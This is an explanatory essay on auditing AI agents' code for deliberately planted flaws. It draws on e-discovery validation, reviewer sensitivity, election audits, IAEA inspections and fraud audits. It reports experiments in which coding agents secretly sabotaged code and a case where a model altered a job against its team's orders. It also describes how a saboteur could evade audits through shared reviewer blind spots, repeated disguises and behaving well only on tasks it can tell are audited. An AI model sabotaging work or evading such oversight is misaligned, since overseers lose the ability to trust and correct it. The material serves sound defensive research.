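One of their examples, based loosely on a patent dispute between the chip makers Qualcomm and Broadcom, resembles the search for a single planted flaw. Suppose Broadcom asks for all 100,000 documents about patent filings and all 21 documents about a video standards group. If Qualcomm trains one classifier for both requests, the classifier may learn to recognise patent documents and miss the others. A search that found every patent document and none of the 21 would have a recall of 99.98%.

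Overall recall can also hide larger gaps. In another of their examples, a search finds 700 of 800 relevant reports but only 50 of 200 relevant emails. Its overall recall is 75%, which many parties would accept, but its recall for emails is 25%.

The video game company Epic made a similar complaint in its antitrust case against Apple. According to Epic, 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents that Apple produced were versions of one automatically generated email. Epic argued that if the validation counted these emails, Apple could report a recall above 75% while finding only 57% of the other relevant documents. The arithmetic is right. If the other 1.6 million documents Apple produced were 57% of the relevant ones, there were about 2.8 million to find. Including the emails, Apple would have found 3.8 million out of 5 million, or 76%. This was one side's argument in a dispute over how to validate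 the search, and it does not show that Apple intended to mislead anyone.

A party can also interfere with the validation itself. In a later book chapter, *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano describe two ways of doing so that correspond to problems in a code audit:

- The party can judge the validation sample by a narrower standard of relevance. If the search found 70 of the 100 relevant documents in a sample, and the party's lawyers reclassify 20 of the 30 missed ones as irrelevant, the estimated recall rises from 70% to 87.5%.
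- The party can filter the collection with keywords first and calculate recall only for what is left. If the filter removes half of the relevant documents and the classifier finds 80% of the rest, the party can report a recall of 80% when the true figure is 40%. This is a gap in the sampling frame, like the one in the XZ Utils example.

Guha and colleagues mostly propose better measurements. They want parties to report recall separately for different kinds of documents, using software to form the groups if nobody knows in advance which kinds matter. The other side could also examine the relevant documents in the validation sample that the search missed, as the US Department of Justice already does. If those documents contain important information that appears nowhere else, the search was probably inadequate. They also suggest that parties disclose more about how the software works, or let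 an independent expert inspect the system and the data in confidence. In the longer term, they want public test collections made from real lawsuits.

They acknowledge that separate recall figures may be impossible to measure when relevant documents are scarce. The 21 documents about the standards group are an example. Certifying 80% recall at 95% confidence takes at least 14 relevant documents, and an auditor sampling at random would have to read nearly two-thirds of the collection to find 14 of the 21.

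Even so, Guha and colleagues think the danger is smaller than many lawyers fear. Courts can already punish deliberate concealment, and a well-negotiated protocol blocks the easiest forms of manipulation. They also argue that most attempts would succeed only partly, because the other side can question witnesses and run further searches. Broadcom uncovered the concealment this way in the real Qualcomm case. But they have no data on how often parties manipulate reviews.

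In simulations from 2015, Cormack and Grossman found that one-phase review achieved high recall on each part of a request that covered several topics, which suggests that it doesn't necessarily miss small topics when there are also large ones. Guha and colleagues consider these tests too limited to settle the matter. Some defence lawyers object to the demands for transparency, which they say lead to long negotiations and make the technology more expensive than it is worth. Guha and colleagues largely accept this objection, which is one reason they prefer better metrics to more disclosure about the process.

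In their later chapter, Guha and colleagues support presuming that a review is adequate until the other side presents specific evidence of a serious failure. They consider whether judges could handle manipulation under the existing rules, whether rule-makers should approve standard protocols, and whether better software might solve most of the problem. They expect even approved protocols to leave gaps for parties to exploit.

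That presumption is reasonable in a lawsuit, where an opponent has the motive and the legal power to look for evidence of failure. It would be a poor rule for code, because a planted flaw may leave no second copy and no witness, and the first specific evidence of it may be the harm it causes. A company that audits its own agents' code also compiles the list to sample from, draws the sample and chooses the reviewer, and no opposing party can challenge those choices. The independent expert is therefore the proposal that transfers best to code, provided that the expert, not the company, compiles the list and draws the sample.

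## What if the reviewer examines the flaw and does not see it?

An independent expert can draw the sample correctly, read the one function that contains a planted flaw, and judge the function sound. The certificates in the earlier sections all depend on this never happening, but a saboteur disguises a flaw so that it will. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a correction for reviewers who sometimes miss a flaw.

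### Correcting the bound

Suppose a share p of the functions is flawed, and the reviewer recognises any flawed function with a probability of at least s. A random draw then produces a recognised flaw with a probability of at least s × p. A clean sample puts a limit on how often that happens, so it limits s × p and not p itself. To get a limit on p, the auditor divides the usual bound by s:

p ≤ (1 − δ^(1/n)) / s

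If a perfect reviewer finds no sabotage in 300 sampled functions, the upper limit on the share of sabotaged functions is 1.0% at 95% confidence. If the reviewer's minimum sensitivity is 40%, the limit rises to 2.5%. At 10% it is 9.9%, and at 1% it is 99%. As the minimum approaches zero, the sample can't rule out any rate of sabotage.

The correction is valid only if the auditor knows s and the reviewer's mistakes on different functions are independent. A reviewer who misunderstands one library may pass every flawed function that uses it, and the true limit is then higher than the one the formula gives.

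False alarms don't undermine this limit, since they can only make the sample look worse. But if the reviewer wrongly confirms sound functions in the flagged pool as flawed, the detector appears to have caught more than it did, which undermines a recall certificate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require an additional safeguard for recall, such as a known limit on false alarms or a further ruling on disputed items.

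The same reasoning applies to a count of flaws. Any particular flaw is in a sample of n functions, and the reviewer recognises it, with a probability of at least s × n/N. The sample sizes for a code base of 100,000 functions then have to be divided by s as well:

| Flaws to rule out | Perfect reviewer | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 300 | 374 | 748 |
| 100 or more | 2,952 | 3,690 | 7,379 |
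| 10 or more | 25,887 | 32,359 | 64,717 |
| 1 or more | 95,000 | impossible | impossible |

The last row is impossible because a reviewer with 80% sensitivity has a 20% chance of missing a single flaw, even if the reviewer is an AI cheap enough to read every function once.

### Why the average is not enough

For ordinary defects, the auditor can use the reviewer's average sensitivity instead of the minimum. If the code contains both easy and hard defects, the share of draws that produce a recognised flaw is the average sensitivity times p. This requires only that the mix of defects in the code resemble the mix in the test that measured the average.

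A saboteur can choose which flaws from that mix to plant. Suppose a reviewer recognises 95% of flaws of nine common kinds but only 5% of a tenth kind, and all ten are equally common. The average recognition rate is 86%, which gives a limit of 1.2% after 300 functions pass review. If the saboteur plants only flaws of the tenth kind, the correct limit is 20%. A single flaw of that kind has a 3% chance of being in a sample of 3,000 functions, but only a 0.15% chance of being both sampled and recognised.

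A certificate against deliberate flaws has to hold for whichever flaw the code's author picks, even if the author doesn't know the reviewer's weaknesses in detail. It therefore needs a sensitivity (the chance that the reviewer detects a flaw when examining it) that the reviewer reaches on every possible flaw, but most studies report an average across flaws.

### How often do people and models recognise sabotage?

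Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* describes a 2026 experiment at Northeastern University in which 107 developers each spent five hours building an online shop with one of four frontier coding agents. The researchers had given the agents a hidden second task of sending synthetic personal data to an outside address. Of the 88 sessions without a monitor, 83 (94%) ended with the malicious code committed. Among the participants, 86% reported a security-related background and 70% had more than three years of coding experience.

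In the other 19 sessions, a cheaper model monitored the agent and warned the developer. It flagged the sabotage in 16 of them, a sensitivity of 84%. But in 9 of those 16 sessions the developer merged the code anyway, usually after very little code review. The monitor and the developer together stopped the sabotage in only 7 of 19 sessions, or 37%. If people can dismiss an AI reviewer's warnings, the formula should use the sensitivity of the whole process.

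The experiment is better evidence about the routine approval of agents' changes than about auditing. Its figures don't estimate an auditor's sensitivity, because the participants were building software and learned about the sabotage only afterwards, whereas an auditor is looking for flaws. The experiment also covered only one application and one kind of attack, and the researchers had instructed the agents to sabotage the code. The developers' trust in the agents gave no warning of the sabotage either. On average, it rose slightly during the session, from 3.52 to 3.71 out of 5, and fell to 2.98 when they learned what had happened.

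A benchmark from April 2026 comes closer to an audit. It contains nine machine-learning research projects, along with one or two sabotaged versions of each that change a main finding. An auditor received a paper and its code, with a 50% chance that the code was sabotaged. The auditor then estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed up to five fixes, in order of preference.

The benchmark scores auditors' stated likelihoods of sabotage by *AUROC*, the probability that an auditor rates a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best auditor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.77 when it could also run experiments. Its first proposed fix was right 42% of the time, and at least one of its five proposed fixes was right 53% of the time. People who had two hours and an AI-written audit to start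 from did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.68 and 38% of first fixes right.

An AUROC cannot go into the formula, because it measures how well the auditor ranks sabotaged projects above honest ones. The auditor still has to choose a threshold of suspicion for acting, and a lower threshold catches more sabotage but raises more false alarms. Honest research code contains many odd choices, and most of the auditors rated honest projects as too suspicious. The fix rate is closer to what a certificate needs, since it measures how often the auditor found the actual flaw.

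That rate depended heavily on the kind of sabotage. When the flaw was an error in code or mathematics, Gemini almost always had the right fix among its five proposed fixes. But for four of the sabotages that altered the design of the experiment, every auditor listed the right fix less than 20% of the time. A minimum sensitivity of 20% would raise a limit of 1.0% to 5%, and the true minimum was below 20%.

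Nine projects are too few for a precise estimate, and the auditors judged whole research projects, which are much larger than a function. Stronger models have also appeared since. The spread between easy and hard sabotage seems the result most likely to last, because an author can always choose sabotage that is hard to detect.

### What newer models catch

For newer models, most of the evidence concerns honest mistakes. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a small Claude model write short Python functions for standard programming problems. Dong kept 110 functions that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different company, read each function eight times without seeing the hidden tests. Dong counted a function as caught if, in at least one reading, Terra reported a problem serious enough to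 block it.

One reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight readings caught 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight would catch about 60%. The actual gain was much smaller because the readings tended to catch and miss the same defects. Pooling twenty readings from three model families raised the share of defective functions caught to 48.2%, but also raised the share of correct functions flagged to 36.0%.

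A better model, GPT-6 Astra, helped somewhat. With four readings each, it caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defects than the standard auditor, at almost the same rate of false alarms. Changing what counted as a finding had a larger effect. A model from the same company as the code's author caught only about 4% of the defective functions when Dong counted serious findings alone, and 59% when any finding counted, but its flags on correct code also rose from 3% to 34%. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance what will count as a clean function.

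False alarms also make a clean sample harder to define. At a false-alarm rate of 16%, the reviewer would raise about 48 alarms in a sample of 300 sound functions. The sample could be called clean only after a person had dismissed all of them, and someone who has dismissed that many false alarms may well dismiss a true one.

Dong's figures probably understate how well these models find ordinary mistakes in general, since every defect had already survived the visible tests. Some defects may have been impossible to recognise. The first three model families missed 57 of the 110 defective functions in every reading, and two AI raters judged that for 44 of those, the written instructions didn't settle what the function should return. Code auditors face the same problem wherever nobody has written down what the code is supposed to do.

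Results on real vulnerabilities are better. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier models on 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large systems, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of them, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol caught the most. OpenAI's specialised review tool lowered the share caught by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it declined to report anything, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost. However, a vulnerability can enter such a collection only after somebody has found it, so the collection leaves out those that every reviewer has missed so far, which are the closest natural equivalent to a well-disguised flaw.

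A reviewer can also reject a malicious change over an unrelated problem without recognising the flaw. If the agent then fixed only that problem, the flaw would go in with the next version. Counting such rejections as successes overstates sensitivity. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 89 malicious pull requests and 50 harmless ones, and grades whether a review names the actual vulnerability and supports it with evidence from the code.

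### Reviewers who expect to find nothing

Lawyers have more experience with unreliable reviewers than programmers do. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, studied the barristers in the Irish insurance lawsuit described earlier. The barristers worked in pairs. Both partners received the same briefing, and each also judged a tenth of the other's documents. Across twelve reviews, partners agreed on 56% to 97% of the documents they both judged. The 56% came from a request on which another pair had agreed 89% of the time.

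For three of the requests, pairs of barristers graded documents on a four-point scale, and one pair differed by at least two points on a fifth of the documents. Extra reviewers did not settle much, because the solicitors who checked the work disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

Reviewers also have reasons to find few relevant documents in a validation sample. Harbison and colleagues point out that every relevant document in an elusion sample lowers the reported recall, so reviewers tend, intentionally or not, to apply a stricter standard of relevance to the sample than they did in the review itself. One request was so vague that reviewers could justify marking almost every sampled document irrelevant. Its estimated recall was 98% with the original reviewers and 100% with independent ones. For another request, the estimate fell from 89%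 with the original reviewers to 15% with independent ones.

ACEDS describes another bias, which doesn't depend on incentives. Validation reviewers often know that everything they review has already been judged irrelevant. A code auditor who samples the unflagged pool likewise knows that the detector has passed every function in it. Mixing in flagged functions and hiding which pool each came from can remove this knowledge, much like the blind assessment that Cormack and colleagues propose for lawyers.

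The relevance of a legal document is a matter of judgement, but programmers can often settle an argument about a suspected flaw in code by running it. This helps only after somebody has become suspicious.

Blinding may not be enough when flaws are extremely rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets in images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. This happens partly because people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly.

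*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of psychology experiments on this effect in a meta-analysis. The experiments involve people looking at images, so they aren't direct evidence about code reviewers, let alone language models. They are still a reason to distrust a sensitivity measured on a test set full of flaws. Half of the projects in the April benchmark were sabotaged, and 64% of the pull requests in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* were malicious. In a code base with one flaw in 100,000 functions, a human reviewer would get far more practice at answering that a function has no flaw.

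### Seeding known flaws

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is for the auditor to secretly add functions with known flaws to the sample and count how many the reviewer reports. The auditor removes these functions afterwards.

Suppose the auditor adds 20 flawed functions to a sample of 300, and the reviewer finds 12 of the 20 and flags nothing else. The best estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity is 60%, but with so few seeded flaws, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it is at least 39%. Using 39% raises the limit on the flaw rate from 1.0% to 2.5%. The sensitivity bound and the clean-sample bound each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence level is only 90%.

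A perfect score on a small test does not show that a reviewer will rarely miss a flaw. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, built 12 pairs of programs with formal specifications and machine-checked proofs. One program in each pair had a defect that the proof did not reveal. The AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound programs, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 75.8% to 100%. As with certifying 95% recall, showing a sensitivity of at least 95% requires the reviewer to find every flaw in a test with at least 59.

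More seeds make the estimate more precise, but only for flaws like the seeded ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state this limit for a related method. They create variants of relevant items by a fixed procedure and count how many the search misses, so their result covers only variants made by that procedure. If the search catches every variant of 300 relevant items, they can certify, at 97.5% confidence, that at most 1.2% of relevant items have such a variant that the search misses.

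In the April benchmark, auditors' measured success varied with who had made the flaws. The best auditor's first fix was right for 42% of the sabotages made by people and 68% of those made by Claude Opus 4.6. A company that seeded its code with Claude's flaws and took 68% as its reviewer's sensitivity would have overestimated how often the reviewer catches sabotage by a person, and could be equally wrong about sabotage by a later model.

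Seeding also produces a score averaged over all the seeded flaws. If an auditor plants ten flaws of each of ten kinds, and the reviewer finds every flaw of nine kinds but none of the tenth, the overall score is still 90%. Scoring each kind separately would reveal this gap, but only for kinds of flaw that the auditor thought to include.

In a tougher test, a team of attackers tries to get flaws past the reviewer, learning from each failure. If one kind of flaw keeps getting through, the auditor knows that the reviewer's minimum detection rate across kinds of flaw is low. If the attackers fail, a more capable AI author might still succeed.

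People sometimes seed test cases to keep reviewers alert as well as to measure their performance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in breast screening, inserting such cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

### Comparing independent reviewers

An auditor can also estimate sensitivity without planting flaws, by having two reviewers examine the same code separately. The method comes from ecology, where a biologist estimates how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake.

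In *capture-recapture* for software, each reviewer's list of flaws is a catch. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 flaws, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. A found 10 of B's 15, so A's sensitivity is about 67%, and the code should contain about 20 / 0.67 = 30 flaws. The two reviewers have found 25 different ones, which leaves about five. A common version of the calculation, the Chapman estimate, corrects for small counts:

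N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each reviewer found, and m is the number both found. In the example, this gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or 29.5.

Software engineers have used the method for decades. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces it to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs. Nobody knew how many defects those documents contained, so the estimates could not be checked at the time. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), good estimates need at least four inspectors.

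Dong's study concerns faulty data instead of code, but it lets us check an estimate against a known total. Dong had 140 items with deliberately inserted faults. A fixed set of rules flagged 92, an AI auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112, so 45 were on both lists. The Chapman estimate of the total from these counts is 132, reasonably close to the true 140. The estimate works here because the two methods were almost independent. Fully independent methods would have shared about 43 items.

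The estimate is much worse when the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the code in the first example also contained 40 flaws that neither A nor B could recognise. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 30 when the true number was 70. In the extreme case, where B is a copy of A and reports the same 20 flaws, the estimate is 20, however many others there are.

More elaborate versions relax some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists four models, which differ in whether some bugs are easier to find than others and whether some testers are better than others. These corrections extrapolate from the flaws that reviewers found. If no reviewer can recognise a certain kind of flaw, it never appears in the counts, and no model can estimate how many flaws of that kind exist.

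AI reviewers share blind spots. In Dong's tests on code, all forty readings by models from six families missed 32 of the 110 defective functions, and those defects were accidental. A saboteur can design a flaw to fit the blind spots that the available reviewers share, especially if the saboteur is a model trained in much the same way. Combining reviewers that work differently, such as a language model and a fixed set of rules, should reduce the overlap, but nobody can tell from the flaws they list how much remains.

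A single planted flaw is the hardest case for this method. If the code also contains ordinary defects, the two reviewers' lists give an estimate for flaws like those, and the planted one may not resemble them. If neither reviewer finds anything, n₁, n₂ and m are all zero, and the Chapman formula estimates zero flaws, even if both reviewers are unable to recognise any.

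## Where does random sampling catch deliberate wrongdoing?

Election officials, nuclear inspectors and financial auditors all use random samples to look for deliberate wrongdoing. Their samples can be small because stealing an election or enough plutonium for a bomb usually requires tampering with many items. How well the method works for code depends on whether a saboteur must also tamper with many items.

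### Stealing an election takes many ballots

A *risk-limiting audit* checks whether voting machines' counts gave the right winner. In the version that Lindeman and Stark (2012) call a comparison audit, auditors start with a record of how the machine read each ballot and check that these readings add up to the reported totals. They then draw paper ballots at random, read them by hand and compare them with the record. They stop once the sample gives strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the winner. If the sample never does, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

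The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit stops early when the reported winner actually lost. At a limit of 10%, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong result, whether the cause was a software bug or fraud.

Suppose 10,000 people vote, and the machines report 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. Moving one vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two, so anyone who stole this election must have altered at least 250 ballots, or 2.5% of the total. A random sample of 96 ballots would miss all of them less than 9% of the time.

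Lindeman and Stark's rule gives the same sample size. At a 10% risk limit, auditors who find no discrepancies can stop after

4.8 / m

ballots, where m is the margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast, here 5%. The formula is close to the rule of three. At least m/2 of the ballots must be wrong, and ln 10 is about 2.3, so ruling out that rate at 90% confidence takes about 4.6/m draws. The slightly higher figure lets the audit recover after an error. If the auditors find a ballot that the machine counted for the winner but that shows a vote for the loser, they have to examine another 140 ballots at this margin.

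If they find no discrepancies, auditors need to check only 24 ballots at a margin of 20%, but 480 at 1% and 2,400 at 0.2%. These numbers are the same for a town and a state. Stark (2023) calculates that about 70 ballots could confirm a presidential result in California at a 5% risk limit. Auditors who had to check whole batches of ballots would need to examine about 26,700.

Sampling stops being useful when the race is extremely close. If the margin is one vote in 10,000, a single altered ballot could have changed the winner. The rule would then require 48,000 draws, so counting every ballot is easier. Even a somewhat wider margin can require a large sample. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) estimates that auditing a very close contest in Tasmania would take roughly 16,000 ballots at a 5% risk limit if there were no errors. That audit would also test only one alternative result,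 in which the last two candidates' final tallies were wrong and all the earlier eliminations were right.

Auditing an election by random sampling depends on paper ballots. Hacked software can change the machine's record of a vote but not the marks the voter made on paper, so a reviewer can recognise an altered vote by comparing the two. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit may be "mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has added, removed or changed ballots.

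They also describe a 2011 audit in Merced, California, that guarded against tampering with both the record and the draw. The auditors posted their reading of all 7,120 ballots online before the draw, so anyone could check for later changes. Four people then each contributed two digits to the number that started the random selection. All 198 sampled ballots matched the posted readings, which confirmed the results of two city contests.

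An incomplete list is a danger here too. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) uses a result by Fuller, Harrison and Russell that a comparison audit limits the risk if the machine's record has at least as many rows as there are ballots. Auditors can add dummy rows to reach that number. If they draw a row with no matching ballot, they treat it as a vote for the loser. Similarly, a code auditor could treat any listed component that nobody can inspect as flawed.

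### A weapon takes a known amount of material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors cannot measure everything, so they sample. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the number of items to check as

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

This is the formula derived earlier for code, with β in place of δ and D in place of m. D is the number of items a state would have to empty to obtain the amount that concerns the inspectors, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion.

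D comes from physics and engineering. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. D is the significant quantity divided by the amount in each item.

A technical manual from the IAEA (1982) applies random sampling to a store of 360 items, each containing 0.375 kg of plutonium. A diverter would need to empty 22 items to get 8 kg, and inspectors who check 48 have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the emptied items. In a second example, a fuel plant has 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of low-enriched uranium. Inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg, which would mean 75 emptied items, so a sample of 470 is enough.

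Sampling works in the manual's example because each item holds much less plutonium than a bomb requires. If each item held 8 kg, a single one would be enough for a bomb, and the inspectors would have to check 342 of the 360.

The average amount can also be misleading if some items hold much more than others, because a diverter could choose the fullest ones. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models this problem with an operator who empties as few items as possible.

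A diverter gains nothing by spreading the theft over several groups of items. Suppose inspectors size each group's sample so that taking the full 1,500 kg from that group would escape notice 5% of the time. Taking a fraction f of that amount from one group then escapes notice with probability 0.05^f. These probabilities multiply across groups and the fractions add up to one, so the chance of escaping notice in every group is again 5%. In one of the manual's examples, a diverter takes 600 kg from each of two groups and the remaining 300 kg from three others. The chance of escaping notice is at least 30% in each group, but only 4.4% overall. The manual's game-theoretic calculation, which treats the diverter as an opponent, gives nearly the same sample sizes.

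A diverter could remove only part of the material from each item, which is harder to detect than an empty container but requires tampering with more items. In the manual's uranium example, a quick test misses any loss smaller than 20%. A diverter who stays just below that limit gets at most 4 kg from each item and has to tamper with at least 375 items instead of 75. Inspectors can then catch the theft with 95% probability by measuring only 96 items with a more accurate instrument. For still smaller losses, they compare the operator's figures with their own measurements across the whole plant.

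A programmer who disguises a flaw does not face this trade-off. A well-hidden backdoor can do as much damage as an obvious one, so the programmer does not have to plant more backdoors to compensate.

The IAEA also expects attempts to defeat the inspection. Its glossary mentions dummy fuel assemblies, false records and material borrowed from another facility while the inspectors are there. The agency therefore distinguishes the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it as defective, and calculates the probability of detection from both. Sampling a declared inventory cannot find material that a state never declared. To find that material, inspectors use other methods, such as wiping surfaces with cloths and testing the cloths for traces of uranium or plutonium.

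### Fraud that looks like ordinary paperwork

Financial auditors look for rare wrongdoing with a method called *discovery sampling*. According to *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, an evaluator first specifies a rate of fraud or error that would be intolerable, and how likely the sample should be to include at least one case if the rate is that high. The evaluator then examines randomly chosen items until they find a bad one or finish the sample. A single bad item can be a reason to review the entire population.

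The guide's example has 500 items and an intolerable rate of 1%, or five bad items. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, an auditor needs a sample of 225. If only one item is bad, a sample that size has a 45% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires examining 475 items.

In many financial audits, missing one small false payment is acceptable. The UK audit regulator, the FRC, describes sampling as a way to get evidence that a population is not materially misstated as a whole. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. If all the payments are small, a material fraud has to involve many of them. One very large false payment could be material alone, but auditors know the amounts, so they can examine the largest payments individually. Nobody can rank functions in the same way, because nobody knows how much damage a hidden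 flaw in each one would do.

Auditing standards are much more cautious about whether an auditor will recognise fraud. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), says auditors must obtain reasonable assurance that accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, though this assurance cannot be absolute. *AU Section 316A*, an older version, explains that fraud often involves collusion or false documents, so even a properly planned audit may miss it. Another archived PCAOB standard adds that managers can override controls that appear to work.

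Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*, an accounting firm's summary of the revised international standard, also rates the risk of missing a material fraud as higher than the risk of missing a material error. An accidental error often leaves an invoice and a ledger entry that disagree. Someone who commits fraud can forge the invoice to match the ledger entry, and an accomplice at the supplier can confirm it. An auditor whose sample includes the false payment may therefore still approve it.

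A larger sample does not solve this problem. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, separates the risk created by sampling from all other risks and notes that an auditor can check every transaction and still miss a misstatement. Crowe writes that a forensic investigation, with a different scope and different kinds of evidence, may be appropriate when there are specific suspicions.

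### How many bad items the harm requires

The examples so far differ greatly in how much of the population an auditor has to examine:

| Wrongdoing | Items | Bad items required | Clean sample | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturning a 5% election margin | 10,000 ballots | 250 | 96 | 1% |
| Diverting 1,500 kg of uranium | 12,000 items | 75 | 470 | 4% |
| Diverting 8 kg of plutonium | 360 items | 22 | 48 | 13% |
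| Fraud at a rate of 1% | 500 payments | 5 | 225 | 45% |
| Planting one backdoor | 100,000 functions | 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

(The election sample is for 90% confidence and the others are for 95%.)

Random sampling works against deliberate wrongdoing when the harm requires many bad items and a reviewer can recognise each one. Elections usually meet both conditions. Nuclear stores meet them if the items are small and the instruments are accurate. Financial fraud may require many false entries, but good forgeries make them hard to recognise. A single disguised backdoor meets neither condition.

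A small random sample becomes useful against a saboteur only if the sabotage requires dozens or hundreds of flaws. A company could make sabotage harder by having three separately written checks guard every dangerous action, so that a saboteur would have to compromise all three. But ruling out three or more flaws among 100,000 functions would still take a clean sample of about 63,000, even with a perfect reviewer.

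### Sabotage that has to be repeated

Some kinds of sabotage do require that many. An agent trying to hold back a research project might have to spoil one experiment after another, because the team would repeat a single failed experiment or learn the answer from the next one. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed one job so it would not do what the team had ordered. If the team had kept ordering the same change, the model would have had to interfere each time.

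Suppose a company samples 3% of all functions as agents write them, and its reviewer recognises 40% of the sabotaged functions in the sample. Each sabotaged function then has a 0.03 × 0.4 = 1.2% chance of being caught. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catch after k acts of sabotage is

1 − (1 − 0.012)ᵏ

The chance of at least one catch is 45% after 50 acts and 95% after 250. On average, the first catch comes at about the 83rd act. To have a 95% chance of a catch within 50 acts, the company would have to sample about 15% of functions instead of 3%.

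The independence assumption may be badly wrong, because an agent can use the same disguise every time. In the worst case, the reviewer has a 40% chance of being able to recognise that disguise at all, and otherwise misses every example of it:

| Acts of sabotage | Chance of a catch if each recognition is independent | Chance if the reviewer recognises all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
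| 50 | 45% | 31% |
| 100 | 70% | 38% |
| 250 | 95% | 40% |

In the right-hand column, more sampling cannot raise the chance above 40%. The company would need a different kind of reviewer. It would help to assign sampled functions at random to reviewers who work differently, if at least some of them can recognize the disguised sabotage.

Sabotage can also be repeated across many agents. If 250 copies of a model work on different projects and each plants one flaw, each project's audit would probably find nothing. But if the company pooled its audits, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one flaw under the independence assumption, and that catch would cast doubt on the work of every other copy.

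Some deliberate misbehaviour is already common enough for random sampling to catch. As described earlier, Anthropic's monitor found attempts at cheating in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts from its research agents. At that rate, a reviewer who recognises only 40% of attempts would have about a 95% chance of recognising at least one in a random sample of 300 transcripts, if the recognitions were independent.

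Once a reviewer catches one sabotaged function, the company should re-examine everything the same model has written, much as GAO's evaluators can extend a review to the whole population. Dozens of sabotaged functions may already be running by then, whereas in an election the full hand count can come before the winner takes office.

### Can the prospect of an audit deter an AI agent?

An audit can also prevent wrongdoing that it would be unlikely to detect. The IAEA says it aims to both detect and deter forbidden activity, and it commonly samples enough items to have a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of selecting a defective one. In the uranium example, that would take 36, 111 or 363 items, respectively. Even a 20% chance may deter a state that expects severe consequences if inspectors catch it.

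In the treaty model described earlier, the loss from detection must be more than (1 − p)/p times the gain from success, where p is the chance of detection. For a single flaw with a 1.2% chance of being caught, the loss has to be more than 82 times the gain. If the agent gains only by completing 50 acts undetected, a loss 1.2 times the gain is enough. For 250 acts, the loss can be as small as about a twentieth of the gain. (The last two figures assume independent recognitions.)

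An AI agent can respond to these odds only if it knows about the audit. Many agents remember nothing from one task to the next, so an agent does not learn that another was caught unless the company puts that information into its training or instructions. The agent also has to believe that the company might audit its current task. If it can tell which tasks the company audits, it can behave well on those and sabotage others.

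To deter sabotage, detection must also leave the agent worse off than if it hadn't tried. If the company only deletes the flaw, the agent loses nothing by trying and can still expect some gain even with a 95% chance of detection. The threat of retraining or withdrawal deters only a model that cares about it. A model with long-term goals might care, because getting caught could expose other copies working towards the same goals. If a person instructed the agent to sabotage the code, the threat of prison may deter that person, but only if investigators can trace the instruction.

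The consequences also have to depend on what the agent did. If a company withdrew a model even after false alarms, the model would have little reason to avoid real sabotage. Penalising only the sabotage caught during training might teach the model to hide it better.

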